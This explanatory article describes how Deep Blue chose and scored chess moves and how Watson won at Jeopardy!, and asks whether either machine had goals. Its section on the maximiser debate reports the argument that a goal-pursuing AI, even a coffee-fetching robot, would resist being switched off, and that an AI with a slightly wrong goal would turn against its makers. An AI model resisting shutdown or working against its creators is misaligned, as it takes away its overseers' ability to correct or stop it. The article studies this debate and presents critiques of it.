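# Deep Blue and IBM Watson: how they were built and whether they had goals

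## What were Deep Blue and Watson, and why ask whether they had goals?

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match in New York. It was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time limits. Watson was a question-answering computer that another IBM team built about a decade later. In a match broadcast in February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

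Many people who write about the dangers of later, more capable AI picture it as an agent that pursues a goal as effectively as it can, and they derive the dangers from that picture. Whether Deep Blue and Watson had goals matters to this argument. They are good test cases because both beat the best people at their task and their engineers published in some detail how the parts worked.

### Deep Blue

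The Deep Blue project began at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, where a graduate student, Feng-hsiung Hsu, helped develop a chess machine called ChipTest. In 1988 its successor, Deep Thought, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) in tournament play. IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell the following year to continue the work. The new name, Deep Blue, was a nod to IBM's nickname, Big Blue, according to the company's history of the project, *Deep Blue*.

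Deep Blue played its first match against Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game and the score was 2–2 after four, but Kasparov won the last two games and the match, 4–2. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gives the fullest technical account of what the team did next. The team designed a new chess chip, more than doubled the number of chips, and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, the part of a chess program that scores a position without looking further ahead. Some of the additions addressed specific weaknesses that the Kasparov games had exposed. Others came from test games against Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster the team took on as a consultant after he beat a small version of the machine 2–0.

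The 1997 version of Deep Blue ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for 480 chips in all. IBM's history gives 32 processors, but the engineers' figure of 30 is safer. In its longer searches during the match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second. Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5.

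IBM attributes Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to "brute force computing power", but its engineers, Campbell and colleagues, wrote that no one factor explained it. The critical factors, in their view, were the size of the search, its unevenness (it followed some lines of play much further than others) and the evaluation function. They also gave some credit to stored endgames and a database of grandmasters' games.

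### Watson

After Deep Blue, IBM wanted another public contest. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) says the company looked for one that would attract as much interest and also have some bearing on its business, much of which involves finding information in large collections of documents. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* says David Ferrucci, the computer scientist who led the project, pitched the idea to his bosses in 2006. But Ferrucci writes in *ASK Magazine* that senior executives had been offering the project around the company for years, and that he was the only one willing to take it.

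In *Jeopardy!*, a host reads a clue and the first of three players to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so players need to judge how likely their answer is to be right. On a few clues, a single player chooses how much to bet and then answers, and on the last clue everyone bets. The wording of the clues can also make them hard to understand. For example, in the category "Rhyme Time", the clue "It's where Pele stores his ball" calls for "soccer locker".

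IBM already had a respectable question-answering system, but after the team spent four weeks adapting it to the quiz, it answered only 13 percent of a sample of clues correctly. The team replaced nearly all of it. The new architecture, DeepQA, generated many candidate answers to a clue and scored each against evidence in many ways. The team grew from about a dozen people to 25. After more than two years, the system still needed about two hours to answer one clue, though the show allows only a few seconds. The finished Watson ran on 90 servers in ten racks, with 2,880 processor cores and no internet connection.

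The players taped the match at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in January 2011, and it aired over three evenings in February. It consisted of two games, with the scores combined. Markoff (2011) reported the running totals in the *New York Times* article *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*. Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000 after the first evening, and Jennings had $2,000. After the second, Watson had $35,734, Rutter had $10,400 and Jennings had $4,800. The final scores were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. IBM gave the $1 million first prize to two charities (Paramount Press Express, *Watson Wins 'Jeopardy!' The IBM Challenge*, 2011).

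Ferrucci and colleagues had said before the match that two games would be a poor measure of how well Watson answered questions. The practice record is better evidence. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, report that Watson won 47 of 73 games against ordinary former contestants. After improvements, it won 39 of 55, or about 71 percent, in three-player games against people who had reached the later rounds of the show's annual Tournament of Champions. Watson deserved to be the favourite in the televised match, but it could have lost.

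### Objectives, utility functions and goals

Ferrucci told Markoff that Watson "sort of wants to get beaten" to the buzzer when its confidence in an answer is low. Markoff explains that the less confident Watson was, the longer it took to buzz. Engineers often talk this way, and it does no harm in the laboratory. But deciding whether Watson literally wanted anything requires more precise terms, which can be defined with two simple examples, a thermostat and a route planner.

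An *objective* is the quantity a system, or part of it, uses to rank its options. A route planner that lists the fastest route first has driving time as its objective.

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the highest expected number. The expected number is the average over an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 70 minutes on the fifth, while the back road always takes 40. If the utility of a journey is minus its length in minutes, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−70) = −38 and the back road has −40, so the planner should pick the motorway. Now suppose the driver has a train to catch in 45 minutes, and catching it has a utility of 1 and missing it 0. The motorway then has an expected utility of 0.8 and the back road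 has 1, so the planner should pick the back road, even though only the utility function has changed.

An *explicit goal* is one that the running system represents in some structure and uses to choose what it does. A digital thermostat stores the number 20, compares the room's temperature with it, and turns the heating on or off accordingly. An *implicit goal* describes what the system's behaviour tends towards although no structure in the system states it. Take an old mechanical thermostat with no dial, in which a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes the heating circuit at about 20 degrees. The room stays near 20 degrees, but the device has no record of that number to consult. (One could object that the curve of the strip is a record of a kind. The line between explicit and implicit is not always sharp.)

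*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which the pursuit of an outcome explains a system's behaviour, though definitions differ. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes it as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) emphasises unfamiliar situations, where one can predict what a system with a goal will do by working out what would best achieve that goal. For example, a route planner and a printed sheet of directions may send a driver down the same streets, but if a street is closed, only the planner can find another route.

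Shah gives the example of two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a giant table. They play identically until somebody changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program then adapts, while the second starts losing to nearly anyone.

An *instrumental goal* is a goal pursued because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a route planner for an electric car may add a stop at a charging station. The driver didn't ask for the stop, but the car can't reach the destination without charging.

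### The dispute over maximisers

One side models an advanced AI as an agent that maximises a utility function. Supporters of this model rely partly on "coherence arguments", according to which an agent whose preferences break the rules of expected utility can lose things it values. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and who will pay a penny for each swap, can pay three pennies and finish with the drink they started with. Supporters argue that a capable agent would not leave itself open to such losses. They also use the model to predict an agent's instrumental goals. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and a machine can reach almost none once somebody has switched it off. Even a robot built to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from turning it off because, in a line Shah quotes, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". On this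 view, a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal would end up working against the people who made it.

The other side answers that engineers build real systems part by part, for particular tasks, and that modelling such a system as a single maximiser misleads people about what it will do. In posts from 2018 and 2019, Shah added that writers on AI risk drew conclusions that depended on an advanced AI maximising some long-term utility function, but seldom stated that assumption. This made it hard for readers to question. He also denied that the coherence arguments could justify the assumption. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, summarises his argument that maximising some utility function does not show that a system is goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, any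 system perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system in fact does and 0 to everything else.

The reply accepts that this is sound but holds that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace also argues against Shah's conclusion. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) takes a middle position. It concludes that the arguments do not show that advanced AI must be goal-directed, but do suggest some pressure on it to become more coherent. Shah accepts that if an AI had goals of this kind, a slightly wrong goal would make it dangerous. The two sides disagree about whether very capable machines must have such goals, or tend to, and argument from first principles has not settled the question. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) still object that the best-known recent case for expecting catastrophe, Eliezer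 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on "vague theoretical arguments" rather than evidence.

Deep Blue and Watson are modest evidence, and they do not obviously favour either side. An onlooker who saw either machine beat a champion would naturally say that it was trying to win. Shah warns that people fall back on "pursuing a goal" as their model of anything that does impressive things, and tend to drop it once they learn how the thing works. Deep Blue's evaluation function had 8,150 adjustable numbers, most of them set by hand, and its opening book had about 4,000 positions in which grandmasters had chosen the moves before the match. Watson combined more than 100 techniques, including over 50 separate scorers, on the assumption that, as Ferrucci put it, "no single algorithm" would solve the problem. National Geographic's *Watson Wins Jeopardy!* (2011)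 remarked that Watson, unlike most earlier AI projects, did not depend mainly on one technique.

Winning may have been a goal of the machines as well as of their engineers. Deep Blue searched for the move with the best score, and Watson's betting code used an estimate of its chances of winning the game. But a rule that rewards a well-placed rook is tied to winning much less directly than a program that calculates the odds of victory, and each machine combined parts that differed in this way. How much of a machine has to aim at winning before it makes sense to say that the whole machine does?

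## How did Deep Blue choose a move?

For most of a game, Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, scoring the positions at the end of them, and playing the move that led to the best score it could force. In the opening, it often played a move that people had stored in it beforehand, without searching. Opponents found it hard to tell stored moves from searched ones, and Kasparov misjudged at least one move for that reason.

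### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

The search followed a plan that the mathematician Claude Shannon set out in 1949. Hsu (1999), in an article on Deep Blue's chips, explains it by starting with a machine that has unlimited computing power. Such a machine could follow every line of play to the end of the game and give each final position one of three values: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It would then work backwards to the current position. Each earlier position takes the highest value among the positions that can follow it if the machine is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is to move, because the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the machine. This method is called minimax search, and a machine that could complete it would not need to estimate the worth of rooks or pawns.

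Chess has far too many lines of play for that. Shannon proposed stopping after a limited number of ply (a ply is one move by one side) and using an evaluation function to estimate how good each position is. Chess programs usually give the estimate in hundredths of a pawn, or points. The machine passes scores back as before, but it now maximises an estimate of its advantage rather than the result of the game.

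In this made-up position, Deep Blue has three possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. Higher scores are better for Deep Blue.

| Deep Blue's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 400 | 10 |
| C | 45 | 60 | 45 |

Minimax picks C because even the opponent's best reply leaves Deep Blue 45 points ahead. Move B would give Deep Blue a four-pawn advantage, but only if the opponent blunders. An agent that treated the two replies as equally likely and maximised its expected score would play B, which averages 205. Minimax uses no probabilities and assumes the opponent always finds the best reply, as measured by Deep Blue's own evaluation function.

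Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose the machine takes the moves in alphabetical order. It finds that A is worth 30. The first reply to B leads to 10, so B is worth at most 10, and the machine can drop it without looking at the second reply. The first reply to C leads to 45, which is more than 30, so the machine has to check the other reply too. In total, it scores five of the six positions. If it had started with C, it would have scored only four, because a single reply would have ruled out each of the other moves.

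Hsu writes that alpha-beta lets a program search roughly twice as deep as plain minimax if it tries moves in close to best-first order. In the worst order, alpha-beta saves no work. Deep Blue's chips therefore tried captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones, and then the remaining moves, starting near the centre of the board.

If a search stops at a fixed depth and the last ply is a queen taking a pawn, the machine appears to have won a pawn, even though the opponent may be about to take the queen. To avoid this error, Deep Blue ran a *quiescence search* beyond the regular depth, which followed captures and certain checks until the position settled. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played evenly against one without it that searched four ply deeper.

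### The search on 480 chips

Deep Blue divided this work among three layers of hardware. One of its 30 processors acted as the master, the other 29 were workers, and the chess chips formed the bottom layer. In a 12-ply search, the master handled the first four ply, which increased the number of positions about a thousandfold. All 30 processors then searched the next four ply, which increased it by another factor of a thousand. The chips did the last four ply and the quiescence search. By Hsu's account, the software on the processors handled less than 1 percent of the positions but controlled about two-thirds of the search depth. That made the software the natural place for complicated rules, which would have slowed the chips down.

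The chips were fast, but each could determine only whether a position's score was above or below a given bound. That is usually enough for alpha-beta search, because most moves only have to be shown to be worse than the best one found so far. When the software needed an exact score, it ran several chip searches with different bounds to narrow it down.

At its average speed in the match, Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes. Campbell and colleagues estimate that a three-minute search covered all lines to an average depth of 12.2 ply, or about six moves by each side. The machine wasted much of its computing power because a search is difficult to divide among hundreds of chips. The engineers estimated the full system's efficiency at about 8 percent in positions full of tactics and 12 percent in quiet ones. How the work was divided also depended on small differences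 in timing, so two searches of the same position could run differently.

Deep Blue completed a shallow search first, then one a ply deeper, and so on, so it always had a best move ready. IBM published the machine's logs in 2000, and they show how its choice could change as the search deepened. Silver (2015) reproduces several extracts in *Komodo 8*, a comparison of Deep Blue with a later chess program. In the extract from Deep Blue's 11th move in game 5, advancing the pawn on the kingside edge of the board scored 18 at a depth of 7 ply, and castling scored 10. At 8 ply, castling scored 0 and the pawn move −2, and castling still scored higher at 9. At 10 ply, castling dropped to −15 while the pawn move scored −5. Time ran out during the next round, and Deep Blue advanced the pawn.

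Silver recalls that this move outraged Kasparov, who took it as evidence that a human had helped. The log comes from IBM, the company he was accusing, but it records an ordinary reason for the choice. After two and a half minutes, Deep Blue scored one move a tenth of a pawn higher than another.

### Following forcing lines further

Strong players look at few lines, but they follow some of them much further than 12 ply. The engineers had learned this when Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, lost a correspondence match to the American player Mike Valvo. They could see that Valvo had searched significantly deeper than the machine. They wanted Deep Blue to look furthest where one side's moves force the other's replies, as when a check leaves only one legal move.

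A program that added depth for every forcing move might never finish its search, so the engineers used a system of credits to decide which lines to search more deeply. When a move was much better than every alternative, the software gave credit to the side that had to play it. It gave less credit when there were two or three good alternatives, and a player's only legal move could receive as much as two ply. The software also looked for threats by letting one side pass. If passing led to a quick loss, the other side must have been threatening something.

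Credit came in quarters of a ply, and the machine kept a separate account for each side. An account could buy extra depth once it exceeded 2. The rule was:

extra ply = (credit − 2), rounded up to a whole number

Suppose three forced moves in one line give White credits of 0.75, 0.75 and 1, for a total of 2.5. The excess over 2 is 0.5, which rounds up to 1, so the machine searches this line one ply deeper than planned. White's credit drops by 1 to 1.5. Black's also drops by 1, or to zero if it was less than 1. If White's credit were 3.25, the excess of 1.25 would round up to 2, so the machine would search two extra ply and White would have 1.25 left.

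The threshold delayed the extra search until several forcing moves had accumulated, because a single check seldom changes much, but a string of checks and threats may end in mate. Keeping a separate account for each side stopped the search from growing out of control. When both sides play their best moves, both are often forced to some degree, so a joint account would have filled too quickly.

All this reduced depth by about two ply throughout the search, but Hsu reports that the software followed forcing lines to about 40 ply during the match. The engineers also tested a small version of the machine on the position from game 5 in which Deep Blue advanced its edge pawn. They estimated that the longest lines in a nominal 12-ply search reached between 30 and 40 ply. Chess players would not normally call that position tactical, so the credit rules led the search to forcing play where a person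 might not have looked for it.

### Where winning enters the score

In ideal minimax, every score is a win, a draw or a loss. Deep Blue gave such scores only to lines that reached a known result.

A line of play that ends in checkmate needs no estimated score. On Shannon's plan, a win ranks above every unfinished position and a loss ranks below them all. If Deep Blue's search found a forced mate, it was pursuing victory in the most literal sense. This rarely happened against Kasparov. None of the six games listed in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* ended in checkmate, because the losing side always resigned first. For most of the match, Deep Blue compared unfinished positions by their estimated scores.

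Scoring draws took more engineering. Every score in Deep Blue had two parts, a main number and a tie-breaker used only when the main numbers were equal. A drawn line had a main number of zero. Its tie-breaker was either the evaluation function's score for the position or the number of moves until the position repeated, which is one way for a game to be drawn. The count was positive if the machine was playing for a draw and negative if it was avoiding one. A table of adjustments could also raise or lower the value of a draw to suit the opponent and the state of the match, which changed how much the search would give up to get one.

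The endgame databases also supplied results that were known for certain. They covered every position with five or fewer pieces on the board, counting kings and pawns, and some with six. They stored one bit for each position, marking it as "lose" or "does not lose", so they could not distinguish a win from a draw or record how many moves a win would take. When the search reached a stored position, the bit determined the main part of the score and the evaluation function broke ties.

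Suppose Deep Blue is defending with a rook against a rook and pawn, and can choose among three stored positions. The first is lost but has an evaluation of −20. The other two are drawn, with evaluations of −120 and −60. Deep Blue plays for the draw at −60. The lost position has the highest evaluation, but Deep Blue compares the known results first and uses the hand-made evaluation only to break ties, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. This rule made little difference in 1997. Only game 4 came near an endgame that needed the databases, and patterns stored on the chips were enough to recognise the draws that could have arisen.

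At the end of game 2, Deep Blue scored itself more than a pawn and a half ahead in a position that may have been a draw. Silver (2014), in the first part of *Komodo 8*, reproduces the log for its last move, a rook move scored at 162 points after a search to 12 ply. Kasparov resigned, but chess enthusiasts on the internet soon found a queen move that might have forced a draw by perpetual check. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), two computer scientists who covered the match in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought the draw lay only a few ply beyond what the machine could search. The score was still a reasonable estimate based on what Deep Blue had searched.

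### When to stop searching

The match rules gave each player two hours for the first 40 moves, an average of three minutes a move, and a player who ran out of time lost. Deep Blue set two time limits before each search. The normal target was roughly the time remaining divided by the number of moves still to play, less a reserve for technical trouble. The panic target was about a third of the time remaining.

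After its tenth move in game 1, for instance, Deep Blue had about 98 minutes for its next 30 moves. That is an average of 3 minutes 16 seconds a move, and a third of the total is nearly 33 minutes. Deep Blue had stopped searching for its tenth move after 170 seconds, a little sooner than that average, presumably because of the reserve.

At the normal time target, Deep Blue played the best move it had found so far, unless that move's score had fallen by 15 points or more since the previous depth, in which case it kept searching. If the score seemed about to fall, or another move seemed about to overtake the best one, it searched until it found out whether that would happen. These conditions came up often, but Deep Blue reached the panic target only once in the match.

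This rule probably contributed to the most disputed move of the match. In game 2, Deep Blue played a quiet bishop move instead of a queen move that would have won material. Kasparov said only the best players in the world could have found it, and suggested that people might have been choosing moves for the machine. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on the move. The queen move had been its first choice, but that move's score dropped when the search found the compensation Kasparov would get. The bishop move kept the gains without giving him that compensation.

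Deep Blue's engineers programmed it to keep searching when a score fell by 15 points, a threshold they had chosen. A human player who senses danger also slows down, but Deep Blue did not work out whether ten more minutes would improve its chances in the game.

### Moves chosen before the game

In the opening, Deep Blue first looked up the position in its opening book. If the book held a move for that position, Deep Blue played it immediately.

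*Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) describes an earlier design whose opening book was drawn from a database of 300,000 games and kept only frequent moves with good results. For the 1997 match, four grandmasters built the book by hand. Joel Benjamin did most of the work, with help from Nick De Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas. They looked for positions that suited the machine, many of them tactically complicated, and Deep Blue checked every position in overnight runs.

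The team also prepared several repertoires, or sets of openings, and picked one before each game based on the match situation and the machine's earlier results with the same colour. A human player who needs only a draw may choose a quiet opening, but Deep Blue's team made that kind of judgement for it. The team used a small "override" book for last-minute changes.

The book covered only about 4,000 positions. When it had no move, Deep Blue turned to its extended book, a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games that covered several million positions. For each move that grandmasters had played in a position, a formula calculated a bonus or penalty based on how often they had played it, how strong they were, how recently they had played it and how the games had ended. The formula also used the exclamation marks and question marks that commentators attach to good and bad moves. Kasparov's own games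 counted for more than a weaker player's, so his past moves influenced Deep Blue's choices against him.

Campbell and colleagues give the example of a 10-point bonus for d4, moving White's queen's pawn two squares on the first move. Deep Blue would search as usual, but it would play d4 as long as d4 scored no more than 10 points below the best alternative. If the search scored d4 at 25 and the best other move at 32, the bonus would raise d4 to 35 and Deep Blue would play it. If the other move scored 40, Deep Blue would play that move despite the grandmasters' preference for d4.

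Bonuses could reach half a pawn, which is a lot when a tenth of a pawn can decide a move, as in game 5. If one move had a very large bonus and the others had much smaller ones, Deep Blue could play it immediately without searching, which saved time for later.

Deep Blue made 17 of its 45 moves without any search in game 2, which it won and which shook Kasparov most. The first nine moves came from the opening book, and the next eight were automatic moves from the extended book. Deep Blue searched for its 18th and 19th moves, with bonuses of 17 and 9 points for the moves it went on to play. Kasparov then took the game beyond known positions.

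The extended book could also guide play without the opening book. In the second game of the 1996 match, a configuration error left Deep Blue with no opening book, but it still followed established theory up to the 13th move. It went on to lose the game.

### The knight sacrifice in game 6

The match was tied before the last game, on 11 May 1997. Kasparov played Black and chose the Caro-Kann Defence. Seirawan, one of the match commentators, wrote in his notes, *1997 Rematch*, that the choice disappointed him because Kasparov rarely played this opening and it did not suit his style. On his seventh move, Kasparov advanced a pawn to attack a white knight. Deep Blue could have retreated the knight, but instead used it to capture a pawn on the square e6, where Black could take the knight.

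Deep Blue had given up a knight, worth about three pawns, for one pawn and an attack on a king that could no longer find shelter. The value of such an attack is hard to detect in a search because it may take many moves to lead to anything definite. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves and about an hour's play. To a spectator, it looked as if the machine had taken a bold risk in the deciding game.

Kasparov later explained, in a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, that he knew the sacrifice was strong but did not expect a computer to play it. He reasoned that machines give up a piece for a pawn only when they can calculate a concrete return. When Deep Blue took on e6 immediately, he concluded that somebody had entered the move in advance. Schaeffer and Plaat's simpler theory at the time was that he had played two moves of a familiar sequence in the wrong order. Hsu, in his memoir *Behind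 Deep Blue*, leaned towards the view that Kasparov was deliberately trying to exploit a weakness of computers.

Illescas gave his account in a 2009 interview with the magazine *New in Chess*. The team had worked on this line on the morning of the game, according to *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'*, a summary by the blog The Chess Connoisseur (2009). The South African newspaper Cape Argus (2024) quotes Illescas as saying that they told Deep Blue to "take on e6 and don't check the database" if the pawn move came. Kasparov wrote to the magazine that such comments justified his doubts about IBM. According to the blog, he had never played the variation before and did not believe that the team had prepared for it that same day by coincidence.

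Illescas was speaking 12 years after the event, and his story seems to conflict with the engineers' statement that none of their preparation aimed specifically at Kasparov came up in the match. The two may be compatible if the engineers meant only the main book and the morning's work went into the override book, which existed for such changes. Even without his story, there is reason to think the move was stored. The sacrifice was about ten years old, and Cape Argus credits it to the grandmaster Efim Geller. A 1997 chess column in The Spectator pointed out that a standard openings manual of 1989, which the columnist had written with Kasparov, had already condemned Kasparov's pawn move. Anyone preparing an opening book for this line would have had good reason to include the reply.

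So the boldness belonged to the grandmasters who had first tried the sacrifice and to the people who stored it. Kasparov may have been right about what Deep Blue's search would have chosen, but his prediction failed because the machine played a stored move instead of searching.

According to Cape Argus, Deep Blue's opening book ended at the 11th move. Kasparov's reply was new, and the machine played its last eight moves, including the one that won his queen, without a stored line to follow.

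### Who decided what

| Choice | What decided it | Who had fixed that |
|---|---|---|
| Which openings to play in a game | The match situation and earlier results with the same colour | The team, before the game |
| A move in the opening book or override book | The stored move, with no search | Benjamin and the other grandmasters; the team, for late changes |
| An automatic extended-book move | A bonus far larger than any other move's, with no search | Grandmasters through their past games; the engineers, who wrote the formula |
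| A move with a smaller bonus | The search score plus the bonus | The same people, together with those who built the evaluation function |
| An ordinary move after the opening | The best minimax score | The engineers and their grandmaster advisers, through the evaluation function |
| Which lines to follow further | Credit for forced moves | The engineers |
| A choice between stored endgame positions | Lose or does-not-lose, then the evaluation function | The rules of chess for the first part; the builders of the evaluation function for the second |
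| When to stop searching | The normal and panic targets and the 15-point rule | The match rules and the engineers |

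## How did Deep Blue score a position, and who set the numbers?

Deep Blue scored each position where its search stopped by recognising patterns, such as a rook on an open file or a king with no pawns in front of it, and adding up a value for each. The engineers and their grandmaster adviser, Joel Benjamin, chose most of these values by hand, often to correct a fault Benjamin had found by playing against the machine.

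### A sum of about 8,000 values

TSCP, a simple chess program much smaller than Deep Blue, shows the principle. Its author set the values by hand, and *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths* (Paulsen and Fürnkranz, 2010) gives them. A pawn is worth 100 points and a rook 500. A rook is worth 15 more on an open file (a column with no pawns) and 10 more on a half-open file (one with only enemy pawns). The score drops by 20 points for an isolated pawn, which has no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file.

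Suppose both sides have the same pieces. White's rook is on an open file, Black's is on a half-open one, and Black has an isolated pawn. White gets 15 points for its rook. Black gets 10 for its rook but loses 20 for the isolated pawn, so White is ahead by 25 points, or a quarter of a pawn.

Deep Blue's evaluation function had essentially the same form:

score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₙfₙ

Each f records whether a pattern is present, each v is the value of that pattern (negative if it favours the opponent), and n is about 8,000. Some values were *static*, meaning they stayed fixed throughout a search. Others were *dynamic*, meaning the chip scaled them according to the pieces left on the board in the position it was scoring. King safety was dynamic because an exposed king is in less danger once most of the attacking pieces are gone.

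Campbell and colleagues mention tables that adjusted the score for pieces that work well or badly together. Chess players think a queen cooperates better with a knight than with a bishop, for example, and a plain sum of piece values would miss that. King safety was more complicated. Until a king had castled, the chip calculated how safe it would be on each side of the board and in the centre, then blended the three results according to how easily the king could castle and how safe each destination was.

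Of the 8,150 adjustable numbers, 54 were registers, which held values for single features such as having both bishops. The other 8,096 were table entries, each covering one version of a pattern. A few entries described impossible situations, such as a pawn on its own first rank, and some of the adjustable numbers only controlled the calculation.

One group of 1,024 entries scored the control of squares. It had 16 entries for each of the 64 squares, ranging from complete control by Black to complete control by White. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a *New York Times* article, illustrates why counting squares is not enough. Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, showed the grandmaster Walter Browne a position in which each side controlled the same number of squares. Browne said White was winning because White controlled more space. When Friedel objected that the numbers were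 equal, Browne replied that some of the squares didn't count. Friedel thought this kind of knowledge was too subtle to program. Deep Blue's tables could at least give some squares more weight than others, but someone had to choose the weights.

### Fast and slow evaluation

The engineers built the evaluation function into the chess chips. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position.

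Each chip had a fast evaluation and a slow one. The fast evaluation took a single clock cycle and covered the large, easily calculated values, chiefly the pieces and the squares they stood on. The slow evaluation took 11 cycles, scanning the board one file at a time and scoring subtler features such as pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety.

The chip skipped the slow evaluation when the fast one was already decisive. For example, if one side has lost its queen, a well-placed rook won't make up for the loss. Lopsided positions were common because a search that tries every legal move includes many terrible ones. Hsu writes that in a 12-ply search of this kind, one side is typically ahead by more than a pawn, compared with what the search expects, in 60 to 90 percent of the final positions. To judge whether the slow score could matter, the chip estimated it from the slow scores of positions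 it had recently examined. At realistic depths, only about 15 percent of positions needed the full calculation.

Most of the positions Deep Blue examined never received a score based on all 8,000 patterns. The finer chess knowledge affected the close decisions, which matter most between strong players.

In an ordinary chess program, every new pattern takes time to calculate, so a better evaluation function can make the program play worse by slowing its search. Deep Blue avoided this problem by evaluating positions in hardware, where its chips took the same time whatever values the engineers set. But the engineers could not add a pattern once they had made the chips. Deep Thought 2, an earlier machine, had no circuit to recognise bishops on opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely. The team corrected its scores in software, which slowed the machine and caused errors where the hardware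 and software interacted.

For Deep Blue, Hsu therefore put as many patterns on the chip as he could and let software change their values. He writes that this meant he did not need to play chess well, only to know whether a pattern was important. The design also let the team change the values between games of the 1997 match, so Kasparov did not face exactly the same evaluation function throughout.

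### Rooks on files

Campbell and colleagues describe one pair of tables in detail, the pair for rooks on files. White and Black each had a table of 192 entries. For each file, the chip computed the values of five features and used them to look up the right entry.

| Question about the file | Possible answers | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an enemy pawn on it? | Yes or no | No |
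| How well can the enemy block or guard it? | Four levels | A rook can safely reach the seventh or eighth rank |
| Is there a friendly pawn on it? | Yes or no | No |
| How many friendly rooks are not stuck behind their own pawns? | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 |
| How central is it? | Four levels, from the edge to the centre | Second most central |

The number of combinations is 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192. The meaning of the second question's four levels depended on the answer to the first. If there was no enemy pawn on the file, the levels described how well the enemy's pieces obstructed the file, and if there was one, they described how well the enemy protected that pawn. The engineers called the strongest case, a pawn protected by another pawn, "granite".

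Each entry contained a base value and two codes. The base value went directly into the score. The codes applied when the file was next to the enemy king, where a rook is also an attacking piece. One code was used if the players had castled on the same side, and the other if they had castled on opposite sides. Each code selected a multiplier of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. The chip multiplied the base value by this number and included the result in its calculation of king safety.

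The following numbers are invented. White has a rook on the f-file, Black's king is on the neighbouring g-file, and the players have castled on opposite sides. The entry has a base value of 20 and a multiplier of 1.5, so the rook adds 20 points directly and 20 × 1.5 = 30 points for the danger to Black's king. With nearly all the pieces on the board, the chip counts the 30 in full, for a total of 50. After several exchanges it might count only 40 percent of the 30, for a total of 32. In an endgame it counts almost none, and the rook is worth about 20. (The real calculation of king safety was not linear, so the second part would not have been a plain 30 points.)

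This scaling also made Deep Blue more likely to exchange pieces when its king was less safe than its opponent's, although the table contained no instruction to do so.

### Teaching the machine to wait

Deep Blue used to open files too early. If it could exchange pawns to clear a file for its rook, it did so at once, while a strong player would often have delayed the exchange and prepared first. Benjamin noticed this while testing the machine, and told the *New York Times* that Deep Blue should get points for having the rook on the file even before the file was open.

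The cause is in the table. Suppose a rook on an open file is worth 20 points, again an invented figure, and a rook behind its own pawn gets nothing. Exchanging the pawn gains 20 points. Moving the other rook to the same file gains nothing until the pawn is gone, so the scores favor exchanging the pawn first.

The engineers treated a pawn as half-transparent if it was in a position to capture an enemy pawn, which players call a *lever*. A rook behind such a pawn received about half the value of an open file. In the example, the first rook now gets 10 points before any exchange. Exchanging the pawn gains only another 10, and bringing up the second rook also gains 10. The machine can therefore improve its score by preparing for the exchange, and it gains less by exchanging immediately.

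Campbell and colleagues write that this feature was critically important in game 2 of the 1997 match. Deep Blue moved a rook up its a-file on move 24 and doubled its rooks there, but it did not exchange the a-pawn until move 36. The search found these moves, but they scored well because people had already changed the value of a rook behind a pawn for exactly this kind of position. A chess column in The Independent therefore gave the search too much credit when it said that the machine had worked out this plan, which human players knew, "from first principles".

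Ten years later, a reader of Benjamin's column ran game 2 through Fritz 10, a 2007 chess program, and found that it agreed with all but three of Deep Blue's moves. One of the exceptions was a pawn advance on move 26. Benjamin (2007) replied in *Wolff Morrow* that the move came from his work with the machine. He had spent a lot of time forcing it to play blocked positions and trying to get it to use levers. He wrote that the team may have set the value of levers "unusually high" to make sure Deep Blue would play them.

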